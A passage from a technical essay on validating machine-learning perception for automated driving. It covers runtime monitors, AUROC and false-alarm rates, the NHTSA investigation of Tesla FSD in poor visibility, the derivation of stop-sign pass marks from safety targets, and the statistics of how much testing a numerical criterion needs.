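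*Density* monitors estimate how common inputs like the present one were in training. Kernel density estimation places a small hump over every training example and adds up the humps. A histogram method adds up how rare each feature's value is. This method is simple, but because it treats each feature separately, it cannot detect an unusual combination of ordinary values, such as the foggy frame.

*Uncertainty* monitors look for signs of uncertainty in the model's output, for instance by running several versions of the model and comparing their answers. They fail when all the versions make the same error, as happened in Vassilev and colleagues' test drive at 25 mph. *Sensor-disagreement* monitors raise an alarm when, for example, the radar detects an object where the camera shows open road. These monitors can reveal a confident error, but not one that the sensors share.

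Delseny and colleagues also mention monitors that record which neurons are active during training and raise an alarm when a pattern not seen in training appears. In 2021 they regarded these monitors and OOD detection as research topics, and nobody could guarantee that either was reliable.

Scholz and colleagues recommend monitoring at several levels. Checks on the model's inputs detect problems close to their source. System-level checks compare outputs with expected behaviour, and a vehicle-level manager keeps the car within its operational design domain (ODD) and coordinates the change to a safe mode.

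### Scores for monitors

Most monitors output a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. With a lower threshold, a monitor detects more bad inputs but raises more false alarms. Researchers often summarise this trade-off with the *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen bad input scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

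Suppose three bad frames score 9, 7 and 3, and four good frames score 8, 4, 2 and 1. The bad frame scores higher in 9 of the 12 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A threshold low enough to detect all three bad frames also flags two of the four good ones. Another common measure, the false alarm rate at 95% detection, is the share of good frames flagged when the threshold is set to detect 95% of bad ones. It relates more closely to use in a car, where the monitor has to run at a particular threshold.

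Neither measure reflects how rare bad frames are. A monitor that flags 95% of bad frames and 5% of good ones has an AUROC of about 0.99 if the scores for good and bad frames are normally distributed with the same spread. If one frame in 10,000 is bad, a million frames contain 100 bad ones, and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags 49,995 of the 999,900 good ones, so only about 0.2% of its alarms are true. At 30 frames per second, it raises about 1.5 false alarms every second, too many for a car to slow down for each one.

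However, bad frames are more common in some conditions than in others. If one frame in ten is bad during dense fog, about 68% of the same monitor's alarms in fog are true. A system that receives weather data from another source can therefore give alarms more weight in fog than in sunshine.

### Filtering over time

Developers can also require several alarms in a row before the car reacts. If false alarms were independent, five in a row would occur about once every 31 hours. A persistent fault would still trigger the filter quickly, often within five frames, or 0.17 seconds.

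Real false alarms are rarely like this, because successive frames are nearly identical. A harmless but unusual lorry may trigger the monitor the whole time it is in view. If the 5% of flagged frames come in runs of 60, a two-second false alarm occurs every 40 seconds on average, and a five-frame filter removes none of them. A filter longer than two seconds would remove them all, but a car at 72 km/h travels 40 metres in that time, and in Salvi and colleagues' example the crash would already have happened. Developers therefore need to measure false alarms per hour of continuous driving, after filtering, and the delay the filter adds.

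The return to normal needs a filter too. If the car resumes as soon as the score drops below the alarm threshold, it may alternate between stopping and starting in patchy fog. A lower threshold for resuming, or a minimum period of clear frames, prevents this but slows recovery.

### Four monitors for a motor sensor

Scholz and colleagues tested four monitors on the learned position sensor from their motor controller. The table gives the share of samples each monitor flagged with no perturbation and with the strongest one, which is outside the range the sensor has to tolerate.

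| Perturbation | Should alarms increase? | Mahalanobis | Diagonal distance | Kernel density | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Yes | 3% → 20% | 0% → 5% | 3% → 50% | 3% → 65% |
| Gaussian noise | Yes | 0% → 90% | 0% → 42% | 1% → 95% | 0% → 100% |
| Series shift | Yes | 3% → 78% | 0% → 5% | 0% → 75% | 1% → 65% |
| Gain | No | 3% → 60% | 2% → 18% | 3% → 78% | 1% → 83% |
| Omission, constant fault, short fault | No | 3% → 3% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 1% → 1% |

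The diagonal distance is a simplified version of the Mahalanobis distance that needs less computation. It raises the fewest needless alarms for gain but misses most samples with bias or a series shift. The histogram method does best on bias and noise but flags 83% of samples with a changed gain, although the table lists the sensor as still accurate in that case. Scholz and colleagues conclude that no single method detects every kind of perturbation, and they recommend adding other checks at the system level.

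The paper's text and table do not fully agree. The text says that no monitor fully meets the requirements for Gaussian noise and ranks the diagonal distance first, but in the table the histogram method rises from 0% to 100%, as required. The text also lists gain both as a perturbation that the sensor tolerates and as one that degrades it.

Two features of the test probably make the monitors look better than they are. Scholz and colleagues tuned the threshold separately for each method and perturbation, whereas a monitor in a car has to use one setting because nobody knows in advance what will go wrong. They also accepted the missing alarms for omissions, constant faults and short faults because the sensor passed its robustness tests for these, but it was almost certain to pass those tests.

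### A monitor for camera images

Salvi and colleagues built a monitor for YOLOv5x6, a publicly available object detector, using photographs from BDD100K. The monitor examines driving conditions instead of the model, describing each image by its weather, type of road, time of day, brightness, contrast, clearness and blur. It then groups similar conditions and learns in which groups the detector tends to miss objects. The detector was unreliable in two of the ten groups, one of which was clear weather on city streets at night with poor visibility. Engineers can understand these groups and exclude them from the ODD. The approach also works after retraining, because it needs no access to the network's interior.

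Salvi and colleagues compared monitors by the share of all images in which the monitor flags a real error (the *safety gain*), misses one (the *residual hazard*) or raises a false alarm (the *availability cost*). The last two columns follow from these figures.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors flagged | Correct images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.236 | 51% | 39% |
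| Naive Bayes | 0.185 | 0.290 | 0.208 | 39% | 40% |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.206 | 47% | 35% |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.442 | 0.050 | 7% | 9% |
| Salvi and colleagues' monitor | 0.018 | 0.397 | 0.014 | 4% | 2% |

A useful monitor flags errors much more often than correct images, and none of these does. Salvi and colleagues say that two of the trained monitors improved safety about as much as random guessing. Their own monitor rarely interrupts the car, but it misses 96% of the errors.

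The figures are also uncertain. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the detector's error rate, which is the same for every monitor, but the totals range from 0.40 to 0.47. A random monitor cannot tell errors from correct images, yet its row shows a gap of 12 percentage points, so the gaps in the other rows may not mean much.

In a second comparison, which counted only errors that could lead to a collision with a stopped vehicle, Salvi and colleagues' monitor had a safety gain of zero. The neural network flagged about 85% of these errors but also raised false alarms on 77% of all images. Only about a dozen of some 2,300 images (0.5%) contained such errors, so the ranking could easily change with more data. Salvi and colleagues attribute their low safety gain to the ODD, which already excludes the worst conditions and leaves the monitor little to improve. That may be part of the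 reason, but the detector still missed something in about 40% of images within this ODD. The tables therefore do not support the abstract's claim that the monitor increases safety more than others do.

### Unusual inputs or likely errors

Scholz and colleagues' monitors are designed to detect unusual inputs, while Salvi and colleagues' monitor is designed to detect conditions in which the model is likely to be wrong. Those inputs and conditions can differ widely. Suppose a detector processes 100,000 frames, of which 1,000 are unlike the training data. It is wrong on 200 of those and on 990 of the 99,000 familiar frames. A perfect monitor for unusual inputs would raise 800 needless alarms and catch only 200 of the 1,190 errors, or 17%. It would miss the other 990, including any caused by a partly hidden sign on an ordinary day.

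Predicting a model's errors is the right objective for a monitor, but training it requires labelled examples of those errors. Because the monitor learns from mistakes the model has already made, it has little basis for judging scenes unlike those examples. The model's own confidence is also least reliable in such scenes.

Unusual inputs are also worth detecting when the model is right about them, because they are a sign that the assumptions A in Burton's contract may no longer hold, and the guarantee depends on those assumptions. This justifies caution, though not necessarily an emergency stop.

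A car can respond differently to a signal that a scene is unusual and a signal that its perception is likely wrong. An unusual but apparently harmless scene could make it slow down slightly and save the recording for its developers, while a likely error about an object in its path could trigger braking. Developers should judge the braking monitor by how many dangerous errors it detects in time, because a monitor can have a high AUROC for distinguishing fog from sunshine and still miss those errors.

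### The investigation of Tesla's driving software

Since 2024, US investigators have been examining a camera monitor of this kind in ordinary traffic. It is part of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates but requires a driver who can take over. According to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021 and introduced the monitor, called a degradation detection system, as part of that change. It is meant to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and alert the driver.

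On 17 October 2024, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD system in reduced visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) reports that the evaluation covers about 2.41 million vehicles. Four crashes prompted the investigation, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. In one of them, a 2021 Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian.

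On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). By then, NHTSA had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, and Just Auto reports that the agency was examining six more. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. It will assess whether the system can detect degradation and alert the driver early enough for the driver to respond (NHTSA, 2026).

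Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes NHTSA's conclusion that, in the crashes reviewed so far, Tesla's FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert "until immediately before the crash occurred". FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Most published scores for monitors would count an alert half a second before impact as a successful detection, even though it would come too late for a driver to act on.

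Tesla has since updated the degradation detection system. According to its own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, but this does not mean it would have prevented them. Jalopnik also quotes NHTSA's concern that limits in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting.

The nine crashes show that the monitor can fail, but they cannot be used to estimate how often, because the reports leave out cases in which an alert came in time and do not include the number of miles that FSD has driven in fog or glare. The crashes also do not show whether radar would have helped. Jalopnik argues that it would have, and quotes Elon Musk's contrary view that vision had become so good that radar only added noise. Sun glare that blinds several cameras at once is a clear case of a common mode fault, and radar would not share it. But whether radar would have prevented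 a particular crash depends on how the software combined the data from both sensors, and a system that gave more weight to the blinded cameras could still have crashed.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for further information. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report that relies on Electrek, says the letter contains 24 requests, with answers due by 12 August and fines of up to $27,874 a day for failing to respond. One request concerns an internal Tesla document whose title translates roughly as "Radar saves us". NHTSA is also looking into a 2024 change that, according to the same report, turned the degradation alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. If drivers react later to the quieter alert, the fallback is weaker even if the monitor detects as much as before. By early October 2026, NHTSA had apparently neither closed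 the investigation nor announced a recall.

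## From a vehicle safety target to a pass mark for the model

A vehicle safety target limits how often a whole car may crash in traffic, but developers test its detector on labelled images. To set a pass mark for that test, they have to work out how often the detector may fail before the car becomes too dangerous, then find the test score that corresponds to that failure rate. Both steps rely on assumptions, and a wrong one can let an unsafe detector pass.

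### Acceptance criteria, validation targets and pass marks

ISO 21448 defines an *acceptance criterion* as a "criterion representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk" and a *validation target* as a "value to argue that the acceptance criterion is met". *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) notes that a validation target can apply to harm, a hazardous behaviour or even a triggering condition. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) derives a validation target for field tests, where the target determines how much driving on real roads the developers need.

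A *pass mark* is the score a component must reach in a test. ISO 21448 uses the term "performance targets" for parts of a system but does not define it, as Patel and Jung (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*.

| Threshold | Illustrative example |
|---|---|
| Acceptance criterion | At most one serious injury per 100 million miles because the car ran a stop sign |
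| Validation target | A stated number of miles driven without running a stop sign |
| Pass mark | An average precision of at least 0.90 on test images of stop signs |

Developers can justify an acceptance criterion by arguing, for example, that the new system is at least as safe overall as what it replaces, or that its risk is as low as reasonably practicable. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes the benchmark as the risk posed by a competent human driver or by the existing system.

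Aviation guidance limits catastrophic failures to less than one per billion hours. ISO 21448 sets no such figure, and Putze and colleagues find that its main clauses do not require developers to quantify risk. The standard does require that no known scenario pose an unreasonable risk to specific road users, so a low average risk is not enough. A car that ran the stop sign outside one school every morning would fail this condition, even if it drove safely everywhere else.

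### From injuries to missed signs

An annex to ISO 21448 shows how to derive a tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour from an acceptance criterion. In simplified notation, the formula is

A = R · P_E · P_C · P_S

A is the tolerable rate of harm, and R is the rate of the hazardous behaviour. P_E is the probability that the behaviour occurs in a situation where it can cause harm, P_C is the probability that nobody then prevents the accident, and P_S is the probability that the harm is as severe as the criterion specifies.

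Suppose the limit is one serious injury per 100 million miles. Suppose also that a car that runs a stop sign meets crossing traffic one time in 50, that one in 10 of those encounters ends in a crash, and that one crash in five causes a serious injury. Running a stop sign then has a 0.0004 probability of causing a serious injury, so the car may run at most one stop sign every 40,000 miles.

Hawkins starts his stop-sign example at this level, with a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. He gives no figure, but in the example above it would be 0.025, assuming that the car runs every sign it misses. Engineers then convert this rate into a pass mark, the highest acceptable probability of missing each sign, which depends on where the car drives. A car that passes 200 stop signs per 1,000 miles may miss one in 8,000, while a car that passes 4,000 may miss only one in 160,000.

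Putze and colleagues criticise the formula on three grounds:

- The probabilities depend on more than the formula allows. The chance of a serious injury, for instance, depends on how fast the car ran the sign.
- The formula covers only one route to the harm, although there are usually several. In their example, ice plates fall from a lorry and hit the car, either because it followed too closely or because it swerved and still failed to avoid them.
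- The annex treats the probabilities as known from field data, although they depend partly on the system itself. A car whose navigation prefers motorways meets different hazards from one that prefers back roads.

They propose adding up every known combination of a triggering condition T, a hazardous behaviour B and a hazardous event E:

P(harm) ≤ Σ P(T) · P(B | T) · P(E | B, T) · P(harm | E, B, T)

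Each term in the sum uses part of the allowed miss rate. If 1% of approaches to a stop sign happen in fog and the detector misses 0.5% of those signs, fog uses 40% of an allowance of one miss in 8,000 approaches. The bound covers only combinations that somebody has identified.

### The chain of requirements for stop signs

Hawkins derives the following requirements from the permissible number of missed signs:

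| Subject | Requirement or result |
|---|---|
| Detection | The component detects stop signs on the planned path in 95% of frames when they are within 80 metres |
| False detection | Where there is no stop sign, it shall not detect one "with a probability > 99% per frame" |
| Position | It places signs within 1.2 metres of their true position |
| Test score | Its mAP for stop signs is at least 0.90 |
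| Robustness | It reaches the same mAP over all listed levels of rain, fog, glare, light, obscuration and damage |
| Haze test | The chosen model keeps an mAP of 0.90 up to haze level 0.5 |

The requirement on false detections is ambiguous. It may mean that the component must correctly report no sign in more than 99% of frames. At 30 frames per second, that would allow a false sign every 3.3 seconds on average. Or it may mean that the component must not report a false sign with more than 99% confidence, which would allow a false sign at 98% confidence in every frame.

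### What 95% of frames allows

At 50 km/h, a car covers 80 metres in 5.8 seconds, in which time a 30-frame-per-second camera records about 170 frames. A detector that finds the sign in 95% of these frames misses it in eight or nine. If the misses were independent, the chance of ten in a row during an approach would be less than one in 10 billion, and the object database could easily bridge the shorter gaps.

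But a detector that finds 19 out of 20 signs in every frame they appear in, and never finds the twentieth, also succeeds in 95% of frames. It misses one sign in 20, which is 400 times the one in 8,000 calculated above. Misses are quite likely to cluster like this in practice, because a sign that is faded or hidden by a branch tends to stay difficult to detect throughout the approach.

According to Hawkins, the information needed to prevent this comes from the system architect. Before anyone writes the requirement, the architect specifies in how many frames the car must detect each sign, based on the frame rate and how the car makes decisions. Converting this number into a share of all frames loses the order of the misses and which sign each one belongs to.

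The requirement also gives late frames the same weight as early ones. At 30 mph on a wet road, the formula used by Vassilev and colleagues gives a stopping distance of about 51 metres. At constant speed, 63% of the frames within 80 metres come when the vehicle is already too close to stop in time. If all the misses fell in the earlier frames, the detector would fail in about 14% of the frames that still leave enough room to stop.

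The 80-metre distance depends on assumptions about speed and braking, but Hawkins gives no values for them. By the same formula, a car at 60 mph needs about 77 metres to stop on a dry road and about 176 metres on a wet one. On a wet road, 80 metres is enough only up to about 63 km/h (39 mph).

### One score for three requirements

Hawkins says that developers must justify why an mAP of 0.90 satisfies the requirements on detection, false detections and position. This score does not guarantee 95% recall, because a detector that finds 90% of the signs with no false detections has an average precision of 0.90.

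The score also does not depend on how far away the missed signs were. Suppose two detectors, neither of which reports any false signs, are tested on 500 signs within 80 metres and 500 further away:

| | Near signs found | Far signs found | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 495 (99%) | 350 (70%) | 0.845 |
| Detector B | 440 (88%) | 465 (93%) | 0.905 |

Detector A meets the 95% requirement near the car but fails the test, while detector B passes the test without meeting the requirement. Detectors usually find nearby signs more easily, but B's result could occur if parked vans hid many of them.

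The score also depends on which classes the mean covers. Hawkins specifies the score for stop signs, which suggests a single class. If a tester averaged over all 43 classes in the dataset, a detector that never found a stop sign but scored 0.93 on the other 42 classes would still have an mAP of 0.908.

Position errors are even harder to convert, because IoU compares boxes in the image, while the requirement is in metres on the road. For example, a sign 0.8 metres wide might appear 10 pixels wide from 80 metres away. A box placed one metre to the side is 12.5 pixels off and does not overlap the sign, so its IoU is zero, even though the error is within 1.2 metres. A box that is one pixel too wide and one pixel too tall has an IoU of up to 0.83 and counts as correct, but if the car estimates distance from the size of the box, it will place the sign more than seven metres too close.

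Hawkins proposes using distances calculated from video images to show that a box whose IoU violates the mAP requirement also violates the distance requirement. This would show that the test is not needlessly strict. For safety, developers need to show the converse, that every position error above 1.2 metres makes a box fail the test.

### From a haze level to visibility

The robustness requirement could mean that the detector must reach 0.90 either on average over the listed conditions or in each combination of them. A requirement on the average would be much easier to meet.

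To test robustness to fog, Hawkins adds artificial haze to images and applies DeepCert, a method published for image classifiers that combines testing with formal verification. The chosen model keeps the required score up to a haze level of 0.5. But the robustness requirement lists fog as none, low, medium or high, and Hawkins does not say which category corresponds to 0.5. If "high" means a level above 0.5, the model has not met the requirement.

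The visibility that a haze level represents also depends on the distance to the sign. If a haze level of 0.5 means that half of the sign's contrast remains, the Koschmieder model of fog gives a visibility of about 350 metres for a sign 80 metres away, but about 110 metres for a sign 25 metres away. In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, at least half of the contrast remains only when the car is within 12 metres of the sign. On a wet road, a car could stop in that distance from about 20 km/h.

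This conversion lets engineers turn the haze result into a speed limit for the car. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers must tell the engineers responsible for the vehicle if the AI system meets its requirements in only part of its input space. Hawkins mentions limiting operation to fog below a certain level as one possible response. However, the conversion assumes that artificial haze affects the detector as real fog does, and the experiments with synthetic fog give reason to doubt this.

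### As good as a competent driver

Hawkins says an important part of verification is showing that the detector is at least as good as a competent human driver at spotting stop signs in fog. The haze test does not show this because it includes no drivers. A detector that fails above haze level 0.5 is worse than drivers if they can still recognise the signs reliably at 0.8, but it may be better if they already struggle at 0.4.

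A human-based threshold requires an experiment. Researchers could show drivers the same approaches as the detector, at realistic speed and size, and record how far away the drivers recognise each sign at each haze level. They would also have to decide which drivers to include and whether the standard is an average driver or a good one. Vassilev and colleagues cite typical human reaction times of 0.5 to 2 seconds. At 30 mph on a dry road, these give stopping distances of 19 to 39 metres, so the choice of driver could double the distance at which the detector must recognise the sign.

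Equal average miss rates would not make the detector and the drivers equally safe. Both might miss 2% of signs, but the detector might miss signs that nearly every driver sees. Other road users would not expect a car to ignore such a sign and might pull out in front of the car.

Drivers also slow down when visibility is poor, so a car that sees as well as a human could still be more dangerous in fog if it did not slow down. A car with weaker vision could be safer than a human driver if it drove more slowly. A comparison with human drivers therefore makes most sense as an acceptance criterion for the whole car. Using it as a pass mark for the detector requires additional assumptions about speed and braking.

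### Counting the errors that lead to crashes

Another way to improve a pass mark is to count only dangerous errors, or to give them more weight. A metric might weight a missed car by its distance, or ignore it unless it is in the vehicle's path. This can change a result considerably, as it did in Salvi and colleagues' comparison of monitors, but it may leave very few errors to count.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, derive such a metric from the hazard. They start with a dangerous scenario and work out which sequences of perception errors would cause a crash. Then they measure how often the detector makes the relevant error in a single frame, under each condition that affects perception, and use these rates to calculate how often the dangerous sequences occur.

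Their case study concerns a car approaching a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h, with a lidar detector, PointPillars, that processes ten frames per second. As in Salvi and colleagues' example, a crash takes at least 14 misses: nine for the tracker to lose the vehicle and five more to interrupt the braking for long enough. Salay and colleagues derived the figure of five from a physical analysis and simulations. An approach lasts at most 55 frames, so if the detector misses the vehicle in each frame with probability *p*, independently of the other frames, the probability of at least 14 misses is

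Σ C(55, *k*) · *p*ᵏ · (1 − *p*)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 14 to 55

where C(55, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* frames out of 55.

They tested the detector on frames from KITTI that show a car ahead, and added a margin for sampling error:

| Scenes | Frames tested | Frames with a miss | Miss rate with margin | Probability of at least 14 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 0.0000115 |
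| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 0.00206 |

Salay and colleagues weight the two kinds of scene by how often they occur and obtain a probability of about one in 10,000 per approach. They assume that the car approaches a stopped vehicle every 500 metres and that 14 misses always cause a crash. The resulting bound is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame, or about one crash every 5,000 kilometres. That crash rate would be unacceptable, although the true rate could be much lower.

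Testing more crowded scenes might reduce the bound more than improving the detector would. Crowded scenes account for almost 90% of the bound, even though the detector missed fewer cars in them than in ordinary scenes. Their margin is large because the test included only 67 crowded frames. At the measured miss rate of 4.5%, the probability of at least 14 misses would be about one in 10 million, some 20,000 times lower than with the margin.

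The weakest assumption is that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues concede that it does not hold for unusual cars, where one miss probably means the detector will miss the car in every later frame. If the detector failed to detect one stopped vehicle in every 1,000 throughout the approach, the crash probability per approach would be at least one in 1,000, ten times the calculated bound. The method is still useful because it makes this assumption explicit and lets developers replace it with measurements from whole approaches.

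### Requirements on a whole approach

A requirement on sequences treats each approach to a sign as one test, which avoids the assumption of independence. For the stop-sign detector, the car might have to detect the sign while it still has room to stop, given its speed and the road surface, and then never lose the sign for longer than the object database can bridge. The pass mark would be the share of approaches that must meet both conditions.

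Vassilev and colleagues' stopping-distance criterion has this form, and their simulations show why the second condition matters. At dusk, with a tree partly hiding the sign, the mean confidence rose above the threshold of 0.75 at about 20 metres, then dropped sharply and did not stay above it until about 8 metres. With an altered sign in clear weather, confidence was around 0.65 between 44 and 35 metres, then fell to about 0.15 at 32 metres. With a confidence threshold of 0.6, a test that recorded only the first detection would have counted this sign as detected at 44 metres.

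Such a requirement needs far more data than a test on separate images, because 170 frames of one approach count as a single result. It also needs an explicit description of the tracker, because the permitted gap depends on how long the object database keeps a sign after detection stops.

### A pass mark in each condition

Patel and Jung tested whether a target met in one condition is still met in another. They used groups of separately trained PointPillars networks to detect cars and rejected a detection when a measure of the group's uncertainty exceeded a threshold. Their target limits the share of accepted detections that are wrong, calculated for each frame and then averaged. They chose the threshold in one condition, such as clear weather, and applied it unchanged in another, such as rain. They then used a statistical test to classify the target as met, not met or undecided.

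When Patel and Jung treated every frame as independent, some thresholds failed when transferred to rain, to far distance, or between two detectors trained on different datasets. In rain, AUROC did not fall, so a developer monitoring only that score would have missed the problem. But frames from the same recording resemble one another. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, neither KITTI nor nuScenes contained enough of them to show that any limit was met, and no transfer clearly failed. The results are therefore a good reason to test each condition separately, but not firm evidence of how often a target fails to carry over.

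Their target also counts a frame with no accepted detections as having no errors, a loophole that other pass marks may share. If a threshold rejects so many detections that only 8% of frames contain an accepted one, the average share of wrong detections cannot exceed 8%, even if every accepted detection is wrong. In the experiments, thresholds that met the limit after a transfer rejected most of the correct detections. Patel and Jung therefore also report the share of correct detections that each threshold keeps. A limit on false stop signs would likewise need a minimum recall.

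### Requirements that keep changing

A pass mark can also become outdated. If a manufacturer fits a camera with twice the resolution, a distant sign covers more pixels and the old relationship between IoU and metres no longer holds. A new tracker may tolerate more or fewer missed frames.

Between March and June 2025, Saeeda and Abraham interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers about such changes for *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026). They call outdated, incomplete or contradictory requirements *requirements debt*. They conclude that accuracy thresholds and limits on acceptable uncertainty often lag behind the software, and that updates arrive faster than teams can validate them. New functions may also have no acceptance criteria.

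One interviewee said that as tools and methods change, "the risk analysis will give different scores", so the team has to adapt its tests. Another said that tests once came only from Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, but now vary by country. A manufacturer may therefore need several versions of a requirement for the same model.

The study cannot show how common these problems are, because it is small and centred on the Swedish car industry. Some of its conclusions are also the researchers' interpretation. For instance, the interviewee they quote on tracking and predicting objects describes what a good perception system does, not a threshold that had become outdated.

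A formal chain from hazard to pass mark makes such changes easier to manage. In Salay and colleagues' method, retraining the detector changes only the measured error rates per frame, and developers can automatically recalculate everything above them in the chain. Changing the tracker also changes the number of misses that can cause a crash, so developers have to repeat that analysis. If the mAP threshold is 0.90 and nobody recorded how it was derived, developers cannot tell whether a new tracker makes it too strict or too lenient.

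### End-to-end driving models

All these pass marks require a perception component whose output can be tested. *End-to-end* driving models learn to turn sensor data into a planned path, and Abbaspour and colleagues describe three families of them. Modular models produce perception outputs, such as objects and maps, as well as a path. A second family plans without any explicit perception task. A third builds on models trained on images and text, and some of these also generate explanations of their decisions in words.

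Testers can still measure how many stop signs a modular model finds. But if the planner also uses internal signals that bypass the list of detected objects, the car may stop for a sign missing from the list or ignore one that is on it. A high mean average precision (mAP) is then weaker evidence of safe driving than it would be in a car that brakes only for listed objects.

A model without a perception task outputs no bounding boxes, so detection requirements such as 95% of frames or an mAP of 0.90 cannot be applied to it. Researchers could train a small additional network to read stop signs from the model's internal signals, but this would show only that the information is present, not that the planner uses it. A written explanation from the model, such as "stopping for the sign", has the same weakness, because the model may produce it without having braked for that reason.

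Developers can instead set the pass mark for the car's behaviour. The limit on stop signs run per 1,000 miles still applies, because it does not depend on how the car recognises them. In a simulator, testers could run each approach twice, with and without the sign, and require the car to stop only when the sign is there. This tests whether the sign itself affects the car's behaviour, which an image score cannot do.

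Testing the car's behaviour makes failures harder to diagnose. The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash because the car's software had recorded a classification and a predicted path at each stage. If an end-to-end model runs a stop sign, engineers may not know whether it failed to recognise the sign or recognised it and planned badly, so they may not know whether to collect more images of signs or more examples of stopping. The tests also require real driving or a simulator that responds to the car's actions, because a stored recording cannot show what the camera would have seen if the car had braked.

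## How much testing a numerical criterion needs

A pass mark such as 95% detection applies to all the stop signs a car will ever encounter, but testers can test only a sample. A poor detector can find every sign in a small sample by luck, so the sample has to be large enough to make that unlikely.

### The zero-failure test

Suppose a detector misses each sign with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then finds all of *n* signs with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who want to claim with confidence C that the miss rate is below *p* choose *n* so that a detector with miss rate *p* would pass with a probability of at most 1 − C:

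(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C, so *n* ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a miss rate of 5% and 95% confidence, this gives −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, so the detector must find 59 signs out of 59. The 95% confidence means that a detector with a 5% miss rate would fail this test at least 95% of the time, not that this particular detector has a 95% chance of being good enough.

ln 0.05 is close to −3 and, when *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. At 95% confidence, the formula therefore simplifies to *n* ≈ 3/*p*, the *rule of three*. To show that a detector misses fewer than one sign in 8,000, testers need about 24,000 signs without a miss.

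The amount of testing needed depends even more on the wording of the requirement than on the miss rate. If the detector must find 95% of signs on average over the operational design domain (ODD), 59 signs drawn at random from traffic are enough. If it must find 95% in each of Hawkins's 1,728 combinations of conditions, testers need 1,728 × 59 = 101,952 images of stop signs, about 85 times as many as his dataset has for an average class. The smaller test provides little information about rare conditions, since a condition that affects one sign in 1,000 has only a 6% chance of appearing in a sample of 59.

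### What the test costs a good detector

A detector that finds 97% of signs meets the requirement, but it passes the 59-image test with a probability of only 0.97⁵⁹ ≈ 0.17, or about one time in six. Testers can make the test fairer by allowing some misses, which requires more images for the same confidence:

| Misses allowed | Images needed | 97% detector passes | 99% detector passes | Images for 1,728 combinations |
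|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 17% | 55% | 101,952 |
| 1 | 93 | 23% | 76% | 160,704 |
| 4 | 181 | 37% | 96% | 312,768 |
| 9 | 311 | 54% | over 99% | 537,408 |

Testers have to choose the row before they start. If they plan for 59 images, see one miss and then add 34 more images, a detector with a 5% miss rate passes about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

Passing in every combination is far harder than passing in one. A detector that finds 99.9% of signs in all conditions would miss about 102 of the 101,952 images and would practically never pass the zero-failure test in all combinations. To have an even chance of passing, it would have to find about 99.9993%. If developers removed the failed combinations from the ODD, about one in 20 combinations with a true miss rate of 5% would still pass by luck and stay in.

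### From images to miles

The same formula applies to a fleet if each mile counts as a test. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, used it to work out how far self-driving cars would have to drive to match the safety of human drivers in the United States in 2013. The table applies their formula to three kinds of event:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without such an event (95% confidence) |
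|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and a single death would invalidate the result. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries, although they accept that a few million miles could be enough for injuries if the cars drove perfectly.

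This problem is older than self-driving cars. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, discussed the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They considered an observer with no prior opinion about a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failure. For this observer, the probability that it runs for another *t* hours without failure is

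*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one half. To have the same chance of a billion more hours without failure, the observer would first have to watch the program run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

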